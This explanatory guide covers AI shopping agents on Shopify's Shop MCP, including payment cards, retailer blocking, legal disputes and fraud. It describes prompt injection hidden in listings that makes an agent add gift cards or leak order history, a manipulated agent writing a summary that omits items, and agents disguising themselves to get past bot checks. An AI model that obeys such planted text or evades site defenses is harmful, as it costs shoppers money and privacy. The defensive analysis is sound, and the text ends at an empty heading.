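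A limit on the number of charges can also make a payment fail. Many retailers charge a card when they ship, and an order for boots and socks may leave from two warehouses on different days. If the retailer splits the payment, the charge for the boots might go through and the one for the socks fail. A time limit could block payment for a preorder, because the retailer may not charge the card for weeks. For purchases like these, the shopper may be better off paying on the retailer's page with an ordinary card.

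Limiting the payment details to one merchant would help if someone stole them before the agent used them. The thief could order only from that retailer, which is much less useful than being able to spend the money at other stores.

### How much loss the card prevents

If the agent has the number of a real credit card with $5,000 of available credit, and nobody notices a problem until the money is gone, the loss is $5,000. With a single-use card capped at $160, the loss is $160.

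| What goes wrong | Most at risk with the real card | Most at risk with the single-use card |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the number before the agent pays | $5,000 | $160 |
| Thieves copy the retailer's records a year later | $5,000 | $0 |
| The store is a fake | $5,000 | $160 |
| The agent orders the wrong boots for $157.40 | $157.40 | $157.40 |

The figures are amounts at risk rather than likely losses. In the United States, federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges at $50, and many issuers waive even that. For a credit card holder, much of the benefit of the single-use card is avoiding the work of spotting false charges, reporting them and replacing a number that a dozen other stores have on file. Someone who would otherwise give the agent a debit card benefits more, because a thief with a debit card takes money straight from a bank account.

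The card also blocks unwanted renewal charges. If a retailer adds a trial membership to the order, it can't charge the same card number again next month. But the shopper may still owe the fee if they agreed to the membership, and the agent may have agreed for them by leaving a box ticked.

Neither card helps with the last row of the table. If the charge is under the limit, a single-use card does not protect the shopper from a wrong size, a poor choice or a store that takes the money and sends nothing. The retailer also still receives the shopper's name, address, phone number and email address, which a thief can use to write convincing scam messages long after the card has stopped working.

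A single-use card can also prevent duplicate orders. If the retailer's page freezes after the agent clicks "Place order", the agent can't tell whether the order went through, and an outside store may have nothing like the unique key that prevents duplicates on Shopify. An agent that tries again with the shopper's regular card could buy two pairs of boots, but with a single-use card the second charge should fail. If the agent asks for a new card to retry, the shopper should check for a confirmation email before approving it, because a new card could let the second charge through.

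### How the card networks' method differs

According to Hwang, shoppers who pay with the card networks' tokens, which Shop Pay has adopted, keep their card's points and fraud protection. Stripe instead issues a single-use virtual card linked to the shopper's card account. The method reported for Shop MCP at outside stores resembles Stripe's.

The card companies object that virtual cards make it harder to control the shopping and payment process and to identify the user behind a purchase. They compete with Stripe for agents' payments, so they have an interest in finding fault, but difficulty identifying the user could also affect shoppers. If the shopper's bank sees a charge from the virtual card's issuer instead of the shoe store, it may miss a pattern of fraud or fail to recognize a purchase that would have earned extra points.

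PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants agents to preserve the shopper's choice of card and its rewards, but that merchants and processors are still preparing for purchases by agents. A single-use card looks to a retailer like any other card number, so a store that accepts cards online can usually take one without changing anything. This makes it the more practical method when the retailer hasn't prepared for agents.

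| | Network token | Single-use virtual card |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent uses | A substitute for the shopper's own card | A separate card linked to the shopper's account |
| Points and fraud protection | Carry over from the shopper's card | Depend on how the issuer sets up the link |
| What the retailer has to prepare | Possibly support from its payment processor | Usually nothing |
| Main concern | Merchants may not be ready | The card companies say it obscures who is buying |

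Sources disagree about which card networks take part in Shop Pay. Dynamic Business' *Five things changing for Shopify merchants this quarter*, published in November, lists Mastercard, Visa and Discover, while Hwang lists American Express instead of Discover. Discover and American Express cardholders should check what Shop Pay offers them before relying on it. Dynamic Business also reports that Shopify says it never shares card details with the agent. That can only be true of the shopper's real card, since an agent needs the single-use number to pay at an outside store.

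None of these methods was widely used when Shopify launched its own. In September, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said people were adopting AI for shopping but not yet for payment (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026).

### Why the retailer may refuse the order

A store doesn't have to sell to an agent that has a valid card. A Shopify merchant's checkout is built to handle agents, but an outside retailer hasn't agreed to take orders from them and may not know it is receiving any. Its website can stop the agent by requiring an account, a code sent by text message or proof that the visitor is human.

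A store may also mistake a legitimate agent for a thief. The agent may fill in a form within seconds, connect from a data center far from Denver, and pay as a first-time guest with a card number that has never been used. Fraud filters look for combinations like this because people testing stolen cards produce them too. The retailer might decline the payment at once, or accept the order and cancel it after a review. If it cancels later, the shopper has a confirmation email but no boots, and the card may already be used up, so another attempt would need a new authorization. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Bring Shoppers, but Merchants Must Close the Sale* (2026) reports the same concerns from Visa's Pavan HS, who says merchants must work out who an agent represents and which fraud controls to apply.

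A retailer that wants orders from agents can still block them by accident. Walmart is a partner of Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. But TechCrunch reported on 6 October that Walmart's site was stopping agents at a button for verifying that a visitor is human, according to News Wire. A Walmart spokesperson said the blocks weren't intentional. The people who sign a partnership may work in a different department from those who run the website's defenses, and the defenses keep blocking agents until someone changes them.

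A retailer could fix this by recognizing particular agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, has an agent sign its requests so that a merchant can distinguish it from other automated visitors. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reports that Shopify, Stripe and Walmart are among those developing a broader open standard with Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents.

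Shopify has plans for outside stores that would rely less on web pages. Its developer documentation from June describes a Universal Cart, which would use UCP to collect items from merchants on and off Shopify into one cart. Developers can join a waitlist for it. In October, Shopify (2026) announced a beta search of outside brands. This search can spread faster than the cart because Shopify can index public product pages by itself, while an order through UCP requires that the retailer's systems be able to receive it.

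Until then, a shopper who wants boots from an outside retailer should expect some orders to fail. If the agent reaches a check that the user is human, it should hand the page to the shopper rather than try to get past the check. On its help page, Shopify prohibits using the Shop skill to get around bot protection from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. The rule doesn't mention Shop MCP, but an agent that disguises itself to get through a retailer's defenses risks having the order canceled or the shopper's account closed.

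### Amazon shuts Muse out while Shopify lets it in

On 21 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse from its store. News Wire, citing Adweek, reported that users saw a notice saying "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use". Amazon said it blocked Muse because Meta hadn't told it that Muse was coming, Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, and Muse appeared to be storing customers' credentials.

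Meta could address each of these points by giving notice, labeling Muse's visits and no longer storing any credentials it holds, and Amazon could still refuse to let Muse in. Amazon's notice to customers refers to authorization, which suggests Amazon wants to decide which agents may shop, not just how they behave. The notice also reminds customers that they have accepted the conditions themselves. A customer who keeps sending an agent to Amazon after seeing it may therefore be risking their own account as well as the agent's access.

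The same day, Shopify's chief executive Tobi Lütke announced a partnership that would let Muse check out with Shop Pay on all Shopify stores. In *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*, Albu (2026) interpreted the two decisions as signs of a wider split between platforms that admit outside agents and those that limit them.

The companies' business models help explain the split. Shopify earns money when its merchants sell, wherever the shopper started, so it benefits from agents that bring orders. Amazon runs the store as well as the checkout, and it sells ads that people see while they browse. An agent that goes straight to one product gives Amazon a sale but fewer ad views. Amazon's security concerns can still be sincere, since an agent that holds thousands of customers' passwords would attract thieves.

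The partnership covers only stores that run on Shopify, so it doesn't help a Muse user buy from Amazon. A single-use card wouldn't help either, because Amazon already accepts ordinary cards but objects to the agent.

### Whose permission an agent needs

The legal question is whether an agent needs the store's permission to enter its website, or only the shopper's. Amazon raised this question in November 2025 when it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in federal court in San Francisco. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that Comet presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and that Perplexity continued after Amazon told it to stop. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against entering computers without authorization, and a similar California law.

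In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Later that month the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit temporarily put the order on hold. Neither order was a final decision, and the courts may have ruled again since. The court docket lists any later rulings.

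Perplexity argues that shoppers have the right to use their own accounts with software they choose, and that Comet does only what they ask. If a parent can have a human assistant log in and order diapers, Perplexity sees no reason why software should need Amazon's consent to do the same. It also accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising.

Amazon has a good reply in Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Facebook users had let a company called Power use their accounts, and Facebook had sent Power a letter telling it to stop. The court held that the users' permission was no longer enough after the letter. It compared Power to someone who has the key to a friend's safe deposit box but still needs the bank to let them into the building. Perplexity can try to argue that its case is different because Comet runs on the customer's own device and acts in the customer's own session,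 whereas Power was a separate company collecting data and sending messages. Whether a judge finds that convincing may depend on how much of the work happens on Perplexity's servers.

Amazon argues that a business may set conditions for those who deal with it on a customer's behalf. It points to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon says an agent that hides its identity denies a business that choice and makes it harder to protect customers' accounts.

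The analogy has a weakness, because a delivery app is a business with its own customers and prices, while a personal agent runs an errand for one person. A restaurant wouldn't normally ask whether the person collecting a pizza will be the one eating it. Amazon also has a competing interest because it runs its own shopping assistants and can shut out rivals by calling them unauthorized.

Both sides are partly right about identification. Amazon can't set sensible rules for agents it can't recognize, and a store that is attacked needs to know which software caused it. But once an agent identifies itself, the store can block it with a single rule, so it may get less access than an agent that passes itself off as a person. Developers will have little reason to make their agents identify themselves unless stores promise something in return, such as admitting any identified agent that follows published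 limits.

The March ruling may apply less directly to the boots, because it concerned accounts behind a password, and an agent with a single-use card can often buy as a guest. In hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that collecting data from public pages probably didn't break the same federal law. A guest checkout lies somewhere between a public page and a private account. Even where computer crime law doesn't apply, a retailer can refuse the order, enforce its terms of use or block the agent's next visit.

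### Amazon's agent in other companies' stores

Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature, which it began testing with US customers in April 2025, lets shoppers use the Amazon app to buy products that Amazon doesn't sell. When a shopper chooses one, Amazon's AI agent goes to the brand's website, enters the shopper's name, address and payment details, and places the order. The brand ships the product and handles returns.

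For the shopper, this is close to what Shop MCP offers outside Shopify. Both let someone buy from a store without visiting it, and with either, the store may not learn about the arrangement until an order arrives. But Amazon controls more of the process because it supplies the listing, the app and the agent, while Shop MCP gives the listing and the card to another company's agent.

In January 2026, small merchants complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Some had deliberately stayed off Amazon and found out about the listings when orders came in from unfamiliar email addresses at an Amazon domain. Some orders were for products they had stopped selling or didn't have in stock, so they had to disappoint customers they had never tried to reach. Amazon replied that the feature helps customers discover brands and brings those brands extra sales, and that businesses can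 opt out by email.

These complaints resemble Amazon's own complaint about Muse. In both, a company objects that someone else's agent arrived without notice or an agreement. Amazon can answer the concerns about credentials and disguise, because Buy for Me doesn't log in to customers' accounts with the brand and its email addresses show where an order came from. But that doesn't address the merchants' main objection, that nobody asked them first, and merchants who don't know about the program can't opt out of it.

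The same objection applies to Shopify, because an outside retailer whose products it indexes also has to ask to be removed. If agents follow Shopify's rule to confirm availability on the retailer's page, the retailer should receive fewer orders for boots it no longer has, but it still won't have chosen to take orders from agents.

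## Protecting the purchase from manipulation and fraud

A shopping agent reads a lot of text that the shopper never sees, most of it written by strangers. A dishonest seller or a thief can use that text to change what the agent buys. They can also take payment for goods that don't exist, steal the agent's access to the shopper's account, or collect the shopper's address and past orders.

### Instructions hidden in a listing or page

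Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it in order to change what the agent does. It can work because a language model receives the shopper's request and the seller's product description as one stream of text. Developers train models to obey the request and treat the description as information, but models can still confuse the two. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's site for web developers, warns that nobody can guarantee safety inside a language model.

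Merchants write the product titles and descriptions in Shop MCP, so manipulative text could reach the agent in its first search. An audit by the security company Snyk, published on the agent-skill directory Tessl, flags the Shop skill for this reason. Catalog replies contain ratings but no review text, so the agent sees reviews mainly when it opens a merchant's page. Opening the page therefore carries a risk, but it is also the best way to check a claim such as whether boots are waterproof.

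If the boots' description contains a hidden instruction, the agent might recommend them over a better pair, and the shopper loses the difference in price or quality. An instruction that changes the order itself can cost the shopper more. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used language models to help write several hypothetical fraud scenarios for agents that use UCP. In one, the agent reads hidden text while shopping and adds a gift card for someone else to the cart. If the shopper approves the order, or a budget covers it, the thief gets the gift card code and the shopper pays for it.

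Honest stores already write text for agents. Girton College's *Agent Instructions*, a file on the Cambridge college's online shop, asks visiting assistants to "highly recommend" that their users install the Shop skill. The link goes to Shopify's genuine skill, but an agent that passes on the recommendation is promoting software on a web page's instructions. A dishonest page could include the same request with a different link.

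Shopify tells developers to have their agents treat text from merchants and other outsiders as data, not instructions. The early version of the skill that Nous Research reproduces has a similar rule for product data. Such rules help, but they depend on the same model that the attacker is trying to influence. Agent makers can also add limits outside the model. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that they cap how much outside text an agent takes in, restrict what it can do across different websites, and have it confirm actions with the user.

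### How often injected instructions work

Anthropic publishes more figures on this than most AI companies, so the table covers only its Claude models. An attempt is one try at making the agent follow the attacker's instruction.

| Model | What the attacker targeted | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan's test with very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
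| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | A browser agent | 100 per test environment | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | An agent operating a computer screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| | | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
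| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | A browser agent, in 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

The Gray Swan figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also reports success rates as high as 92% against competing models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Anthropic tested the browser agent with an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from that model's system card, the safety report a company publishes with a new model. The card also lists no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so where an agent runs can matter as much as which model it uses. The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

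Repeated attempts raise the success rate, though less than one might expect. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success would be:

- 10 attempts: 1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 38%
- 100 attempts: 1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99%

The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, which suggests that some test cases resisted the attack however often the attacker tried. A shopper's agent may read a malicious listing only once, but the attacker could have practiced on their own copy of the agent beforehand. The rates for many attempts are therefore the better guide to the risk from a determined attacker.

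Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but it doesn't prove the true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time, since 0.977^129 ≈ 0.05. Attackers also invent new methods after a company finishes testing. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

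Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 lists prompt injection among the areas of agent safety where the model improved most over Opus 4.8. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking these attacks, and finds comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A review of the next version's card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, says resistance improved again. Shoppers therefore can't assume that an assistant's latest update made it more resistant to prompt injection.

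None of these tests used Shop MCP. An agent using it mostly reads product records, which leave less room for hidden text than a full web page, and the shopper confirms the total before the agent pays. Both should lower the risk. But Anthropic tested its browser agents with its own protective software around the model. Another company's assistant may run on the same model without those protections, or on a smaller model that is easier to fool.

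The Microsoft market simulation by Bansal and colleagues comes closer to shopping. When a dishonest business in the simulation injected instructions into its messages, agents running on GPT-4o sent it all their payments, while those running on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Both models are now old, but the results show that an assistant's resistance to manipulation can depend heavily on which model it uses.

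There seems to be no publicly documented case of fraud against a shopper through Shop MCP, or of hidden instructions making another shopping agent steal from a real customer. This is only mildly reassuring, because Shop MCP has handled purchases only since October, and a shopper whose agent followed a hidden instruction might see only a strange order. Chrome for Developers reports that attacks on the web are becoming more common, and Mastercard says the same of attacks on AI agents.

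### Fake stores and counterfeit goods

A fraudulent store can deceive an agent without hidden instructions. The agent reads a plausible product page with a low price, finds that the boots meet every condition, and recommends them. The shopper approves $159.20, and the store charges that amount but sends a counterfeit pair or nothing at all. The shopper has lost the money and given a criminal their name, address and phone number.

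Asking an agent for the lowest price increases this risk, because a seller who never ships anything can undercut every honest store.

In August 2025 the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart store and told Perplexity's Comet browser to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card and placed the order without asking. In others, it treated the site as suspicious or left the payment to the user. The test covered one browser agent more than a year ago, but it shows that an agent can miss signs that would make many people stop.

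The seller details in a catalog reply, such as the store's name, web address and policy links, don't prove that the seller is legitimate, because a fraudster can supply them too. If the store runs on Shopify, Shopify can at least close its account. That protection is missing when an agent pays with a single-use card on a website outside Shopify.

A shopper can check a store more reliably with information the seller doesn't control. A well-known boot brand's website often lists authorized retailers, and searching for an unfamiliar store's name can turn up complaints from earlier customers. The shopper should start both checks from a new browser tab, because a link supplied by the store may lead to another page the fraudster built.

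### A stolen session

A thief who copies a signed-in agent's access token may be able to act as the agent until the token expires.

The computer where the agent runs is an obvious place to steal a Shop token. *ClawdPwned* examined malicious instructions in ClawHub, a public collection of skills for OpenClaw, and warns that a compromised skill can collect card numbers and steal the login details for cryptocurrency wallets. Such a skill could presumably take a Shop token as well. The shopper might install it believing that it finds discounts.

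An attacker could also misuse the sign-in link. Approving a link signs in whichever agent requested it, so a shopper who opens a stranger's link could give the stranger's agent access to their orders and address. That agent couldn't spend anything at first, because the payment setting is separate for each agent and off by default.

A token stolen from an agent with a budget is more dangerous, because a thief with full control of that agent could try to spend whatever remains and, if the budget renews, the next period's amount too.

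In Shopify's *Shop Pay payment handler specification*, the protection against this depends on how the agent's platform got permission to pay:

| | Shopper confirms each purchase in Shop Pay | Platform keeps a link to the shopper's wallet |
|---|---|---|
| How often the payment token works | Once, for one checkout | It can work for many checkouts |
| What limits it | Shop Pay compares the checkout's ID, currency, destination, total and payment method with what the shopper confirmed | It works only for that shopper and platform, together with a valid access token |
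| What a thief could do | Very little, since Shop Pay refuses a changed address or total | Place orders, if they control the agent or steal both tokens |

The comparison in the middle column would stop a thief from sending the boots to a different address after the shopper confirmed the order. The list doesn't include the items, so a change from size 10 to size 9 at the same price might go undetected unless Shopify checks for it elsewhere.

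A bank's 3D Secure check can also interrupt a thief, but banks don't require it for every payment. All payment credentials from Shop Pay expire, including those for stores that don't accept Shop Pay, though Shopify doesn't say after how long.

### Leaked addresses and past orders

An agent can leak information without buying anything. For example, it might read the shopper's order history to learn which boots they like, then open a web page with a hidden instruction to enter recent purchases in a form. If the agent complies, the page's owner learns what the shopper buys and perhaps where they live.

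Leaked order history may lead to losses weeks later. A caller who knows that someone in Denver ordered $140 boots on Tuesday can pose convincingly as the delivery company and ask for a fake customs fee. The history can also expose a medical condition or a pregnancy, which a refund can't undo. A home address is much harder to change than a stolen card, which a shopper can replace in a few days.

An agent that never receives the card number can still learn other details about the card. Under Shopify's specification, a platform linked to the wallet can receive the card's brand, last four digits, expiration date and issuing bank, plus any nickname the shopper gave it. These details normally aren't enough to make a payment, but they would make a fake message from the bank much more believable.

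Under the early Shop skill, agents are not supposed to put personal data in web addresses, except to fill in a checkout. A website's owner can read everything in an address that an agent opens. Like the rule about product text, this one works only if the agent follows it. If the shopper stays signed out, the agent has no order history to leak.

### Telling a shopper's agent from a fraudster's bot

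Merchants have the opposite problem, because they need to know whether an automated visitor is shopping for a customer or trying out stolen cards. An agent can claim any name it likes when it visits a site. A digital signature makes the claim hard to fake:

1. The agent's developer creates two matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other.
2. The agent uses the private key to compute a signature from parts of its request, such as the web address and the time.
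3. The store uses the published key to check the signature.
4. If someone without the private key sent the request, or changed a signed part on the way, the check fails.

Shopify asks browser agents to sign their requests with Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard. Its checkout service accepts signatures alongside or instead of tokens. Signing is safer in one respect, because the agent never sends its private key, whereas it has to send a token with every request. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay also build on Web Bot Auth, so a store may be able to use the same method to recognize agents from several companies.

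A fraudster can also create keys and sign requests, so even after recognizing the software, the store or network has to decide which developers to trust. Shopify does this partly by deciding case by case which developers' agents may complete a checkout.

A signature identifies the software that sent an order, but not why the software sent it. If hidden text causes a trusted agent to buy a gift card the shopper didn't request, the agent signs that order like any other.

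In its security advice to businesses, Shopify suggests that merchants may require customers to confirm agents' purchases above a set amount. This could catch a thief using a stolen session, but it doesn't protect against fake stores, whose operators have no reason to question an order.

### What each safeguard stops

| Safeguard | Threat it helps with | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each order | Extra items, a changed address or a higher total | A counterfeit seller whose total is exactly as expected |
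| Agent budget | Repeated purchases by a manipulated agent or a thief | Any fraudulent order within the limit |
| A card the agent never sees | Theft of the card number | Purchases the agent makes through the shopper's wallet |
| Limited data access | Leaks of past orders and saved details | The name and address the store needs for delivery |
| Screening by merchants and card networks | Bots with stolen cards, and some stolen sessions | A trusted agent that follows hidden instructions, and the fake store itself |

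Approval in the chat has a further weakness, because a manipulated agent may also write the summary that the shopper approves. It could describe the boots and leave out the gift card. If the agent had also switched to a cheaper pair, the shopper might not be able to tell from the total.

A fake store can get past all of these safeguards together, because nothing in the table tests whether the seller is honest.

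### Settings and habits that prevent the most loss

Nobody has published figures on how often each kind of fraud happens to people who shop through agents, so the steps below are in order of the largest loss each could prevent.

1. **Install the Shop skill only from Shopify's own address, shop.app.** A malicious skill may reach everything the agent can, including accounts that have nothing to do with shopping, so the loss has no clear upper limit.
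2. **Never type a real card number into the chat.** A thief who gets it could try to use the card's whole credit line or, with a debit card, empty the bank account. With Shop Pay or a single-use card, the agent doesn't need the number.
3. **Leave "Pay without approval" off, or set a small total budget.** A manipulated agent then can't pay for a bad order, or can spend no more than the budget.
4. **Look up an unfamiliar store before paying.** This can save the full price of an order, and it is the only step here that deals directly with a fake seller. It matters most when the price is far below everyone else's.
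5. **Read the items, delivery address and total on the checkout page.** This catches added gift cards and redirected deliveries that the agent's summary may leave out.
6. **Open a Shop sign-in link only after asking an agent to connect, and disconnect agents that are no longer in use.** An unexpected link may sign in someone else's agent, and a forgotten agent may still have a budget.
7. **Stay signed out while browsing.** This saves little money directly, but it keeps past orders away from an agent that is reading pages by strangers. The shopper can sign in once they have chosen the boots.

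## Returns, disputes and who pays for a wrong order

A shopper whose agent orders the wrong thing can turn to the store, the card issuer, the agent's maker or Shopify. Shopify promises the least of the four. If a shopper lets an agent pay through the Shop skill, Shopify processes the agent's orders as though the shopper had placed them, and warns that a dispute might fail.

The agent also accepts the store's refund, return and cancellation policies on the shopper's behalf, so a shopper can end up with a no-returns policy they never read. Shopify suggests telling the agent, "Don't buy items from stores that don't accept returns". This instruction is worth giving before setting a budget, because US law gives shoppers no general right to change their minds about an online purchase.

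### What Shopify's consumer terms add

The help page covers only the Shop skill. But the consumer terms, which Shopify (2026) last updated on 2 March, also apply to services it adds later, so they should cover Shop MCP. Under these terms, Shopify is not a party to the sale and isn't responsible for delivering the goods. The store's own policies govern the purchase.

Shopify also limits what it would owe on a shopper's valid claim to $100 or the amount the shopper paid Shopify in the past 12 months, whichever is greater. Shoppers pay stores rather than Shopify, so for most people the limit is probably $100, less than the $159.20 total for the boots in the earlier example. A shopper in Denver would also have to bring the claim in Ontario, Canada, which is hardly worth doing for $100.

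The terms allow only agents that Shopify has authorized in writing, and each agent must identify itself. They also make the shopper "solely responsible" for unauthorized use of their login details. These clauses govern the shopper's relationship with Shopify and don't remove the shopper's rights against a bank or a store. The terms' liability limit applies only as far as the law permits.

Other retailers take a similar position. According to TechSpot, Target changed its terms in March 2026 to treat purchases by a customer's authorized Gemini agent as "transactions authorized by you".

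### Whether the order is binding

In the United States, an agent can commit a shopper to a purchase. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions or the resulting terms. Every state except New York has adopted the act, and federal law has a similar rule.

Section 10 of the act lets people undo a mistake they made while dealing with someone else's software, if the software gave them no chance to correct it. It probably doesn't cover a mistake made by the shopper's own agent.

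Shoppers in the European Union and Britain have stronger rights. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive and Britain's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, a consumer can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. It therefore doesn't matter whether the shopper or the agent made the mistake. The store must refund the price and standard delivery, though the shopper may have to pay for the return. Custom-made goods, perishable food and some other products are exempt. Since June 2026, EU rules have required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function on their websites.

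These rights are harder to use against a distant store. An agent searching a worldwide catalog may pick a store that has no presence in Europe and ignores the buyer's request.

### What payment law covers

A shopper can dispute a payment because they didn't authorize it, or because the store didn't deliver what they ordered. The protection depends on the country and the type of card:

| Card | If the payment was unauthorized | If the goods don't arrive or differ from the order |
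|---|---|---|
| US credit card | The shopper owes at most $50 | The shopper can report a billing error |
| US debit card | The shopper owes at most $50 after prompt notice of a lost or stolen card, but possibly much more after a delay | Federal law has no equivalent right, but the card network's rules may help |
| EU card | The payment provider must normally refund it; the shopper may owe up to €50 if someone stole or misused the card | The card network's rules or national law may help |
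| British card | As in the EU, with a limit of £35 | For a credit card purchase costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, the card issuer generally shares the store's liability |

In the US, Regulation Z covers credit cards and Regulation E covers debit cards. A credit card holder has 60 days from the statement that first shows a billing error to notify the issuer in writing. A phone call alone doesn't preserve the right to dispute the error. Missing the deadline doesn't remove the separate $50 limit on liability for unauthorized charges, according to the official commentary quoted in BankersOnline's *FCBA Card Fraud*, a discussion among bank staff.

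Most card disputes end in a chargeback, which means the bank takes the payment back from the store. According to Shopify, once the bank decides that a dispute appears valid, it usually credits the customer. It then generally reverses the payment, and the store's payment processor charges the store a fee. The store can contest the chargeback with evidence, so the customer's credit may not be final.

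### The agent buys the wrong size

Suppose the agent orders the $140 boots in size 9 instead of 10. The shopper should first contact the store, which may be able to change the order before it ships. After that, the shopper can ask for an exchange or a return. An agent with the Shop skill can look up the return window, but Shopify directs the shopper to the Shop app to start the return.

The order confirmation is the most useful evidence. If it lists size 10 and the store sent size 9, the store made the mistake and should pay to correct it. If the store refuses, a credit card holder can report a billing error, because the official commentary on Regulation Z includes goods that differ from what the parties agreed among billing errors.

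If the confirmation lists size 9, the store sent what the agent ordered. The shopper probably bears the cost, even if they told the agent to buy size 10. With a made-up return charge of $9 and the earlier figures of $8 for delivery and $11.20 for tax, the loss would be:

| Return terms | Shopper's loss |
|---|---|
| The store refunds everything and pays for the return | $0 |
| EU or British withdrawal, with the shopper paying for the return | $9.00 |
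| The store keeps the delivery charge and the shopper pays for the return | $17.00 |
| Final sale, with no right to withdraw | $159.20, less whatever the boots fetch secondhand |

The return policy affects the outcome much more than who chose the size does. Trying the boots on indoors also helps, since wear can reduce or rule out a refund.

A shopper who can't return a pair of boots may be tempted to tell the bank that they never accepted them. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin expects some people to present ordinary regret this way, with stores bearing the cost. But refusing goods counts as a billing error only if the goods didn't match the contract, so size 9 boots don't qualify if the shopper ordered size 9.

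The chat may support a complaint to the agent's maker. If the shopper asked for size 10 and the agent repeated "size 10" before ordering size 9, the agent's mistake is clear. If the shopper never mentioned a size but had saved one in Shop, they would have to argue that the agent should have used it. Goodwin describes a similar problem, in which an agent books a flight that meets every condition the traveler stated but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveler can argue that a usable connection was an unstated condition. Goodwin thinks such disputes will depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

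### The agent buys something the shopper never requested

Suppose the shopper has a $100 monthly budget and asks the agent to find waterproof socks, but the agent orders $60 trekking poles without asking. The shopper should immediately ask the store to cancel the order, then turn off the agent's permission to pay. If the poles have already shipped, the shopper can try to return them.

Useful evidence includes the full chat, the order confirmation and a screenshot of the budget settings. The skill's instructions may also help, because Shopify tells agents never to buy items the user did not ask for. The shopper should copy the chat before disconnecting or deleting the agent.

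If the store refuses to take the poles back, the shopper may ask the bank to treat the payment as unauthorized. No US law in force directly addresses cases where a shopper allows an agent to pay and the agent's purchase goes beyond the shopper's instructions.

#### The case that the payment was authorized

Under Regulation E, an unauthorized transfer is one that another person makes without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave an "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Under the official commentary, the consumer is therefore fully liable when a relative or coworker who was given the device spends more than the consumer allowed.

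A budget doesn't give the agent a card or PIN, but the exclusion may still apply. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* also includes "other means" that a consumer may use to initiate a transfer. The payment token that Shop issues under a budget plausibly fits that description.

The shopper has to show more to prove that a credit card charge was unauthorized. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines unauthorized use as use by someone with no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Apparent authority depends on what the store could reasonably believe, and a store that receives a valid payment within a budget the shopper set has little reason to doubt the agent's authority.

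Both definitions also require that someone other than the cardholder made the payment. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the shopper paid for the poles using a tool that malfunctioned.

#### The case that it was unauthorized

Chargeflow argues that a cardholder who sets up an agent has not approved every purchase it makes, so the store has to prove consent for each order. Chargeflow sells chargeback services to merchants and benefits if they worry about such disputes, but its point is reasonable, because a shopper who asks for socks gives the agent no actual authority to buy poles.

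The skill also helps the shopper by requiring the agent to ask before each purchase. The shopper could argue that the budget only limited what the agent could spend after asking. Shopify can respond that the setting is called "Pay without approval".

The comparison with a relative who overspends is also imperfect, because a consumer can judge whether a brother is reliable with money much more easily than they can predict when a language model will misread a request. That is a good reason to change the law, but a bank applying the current rules may not accept this argument.

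#### How the arguments apply to the trekking poles

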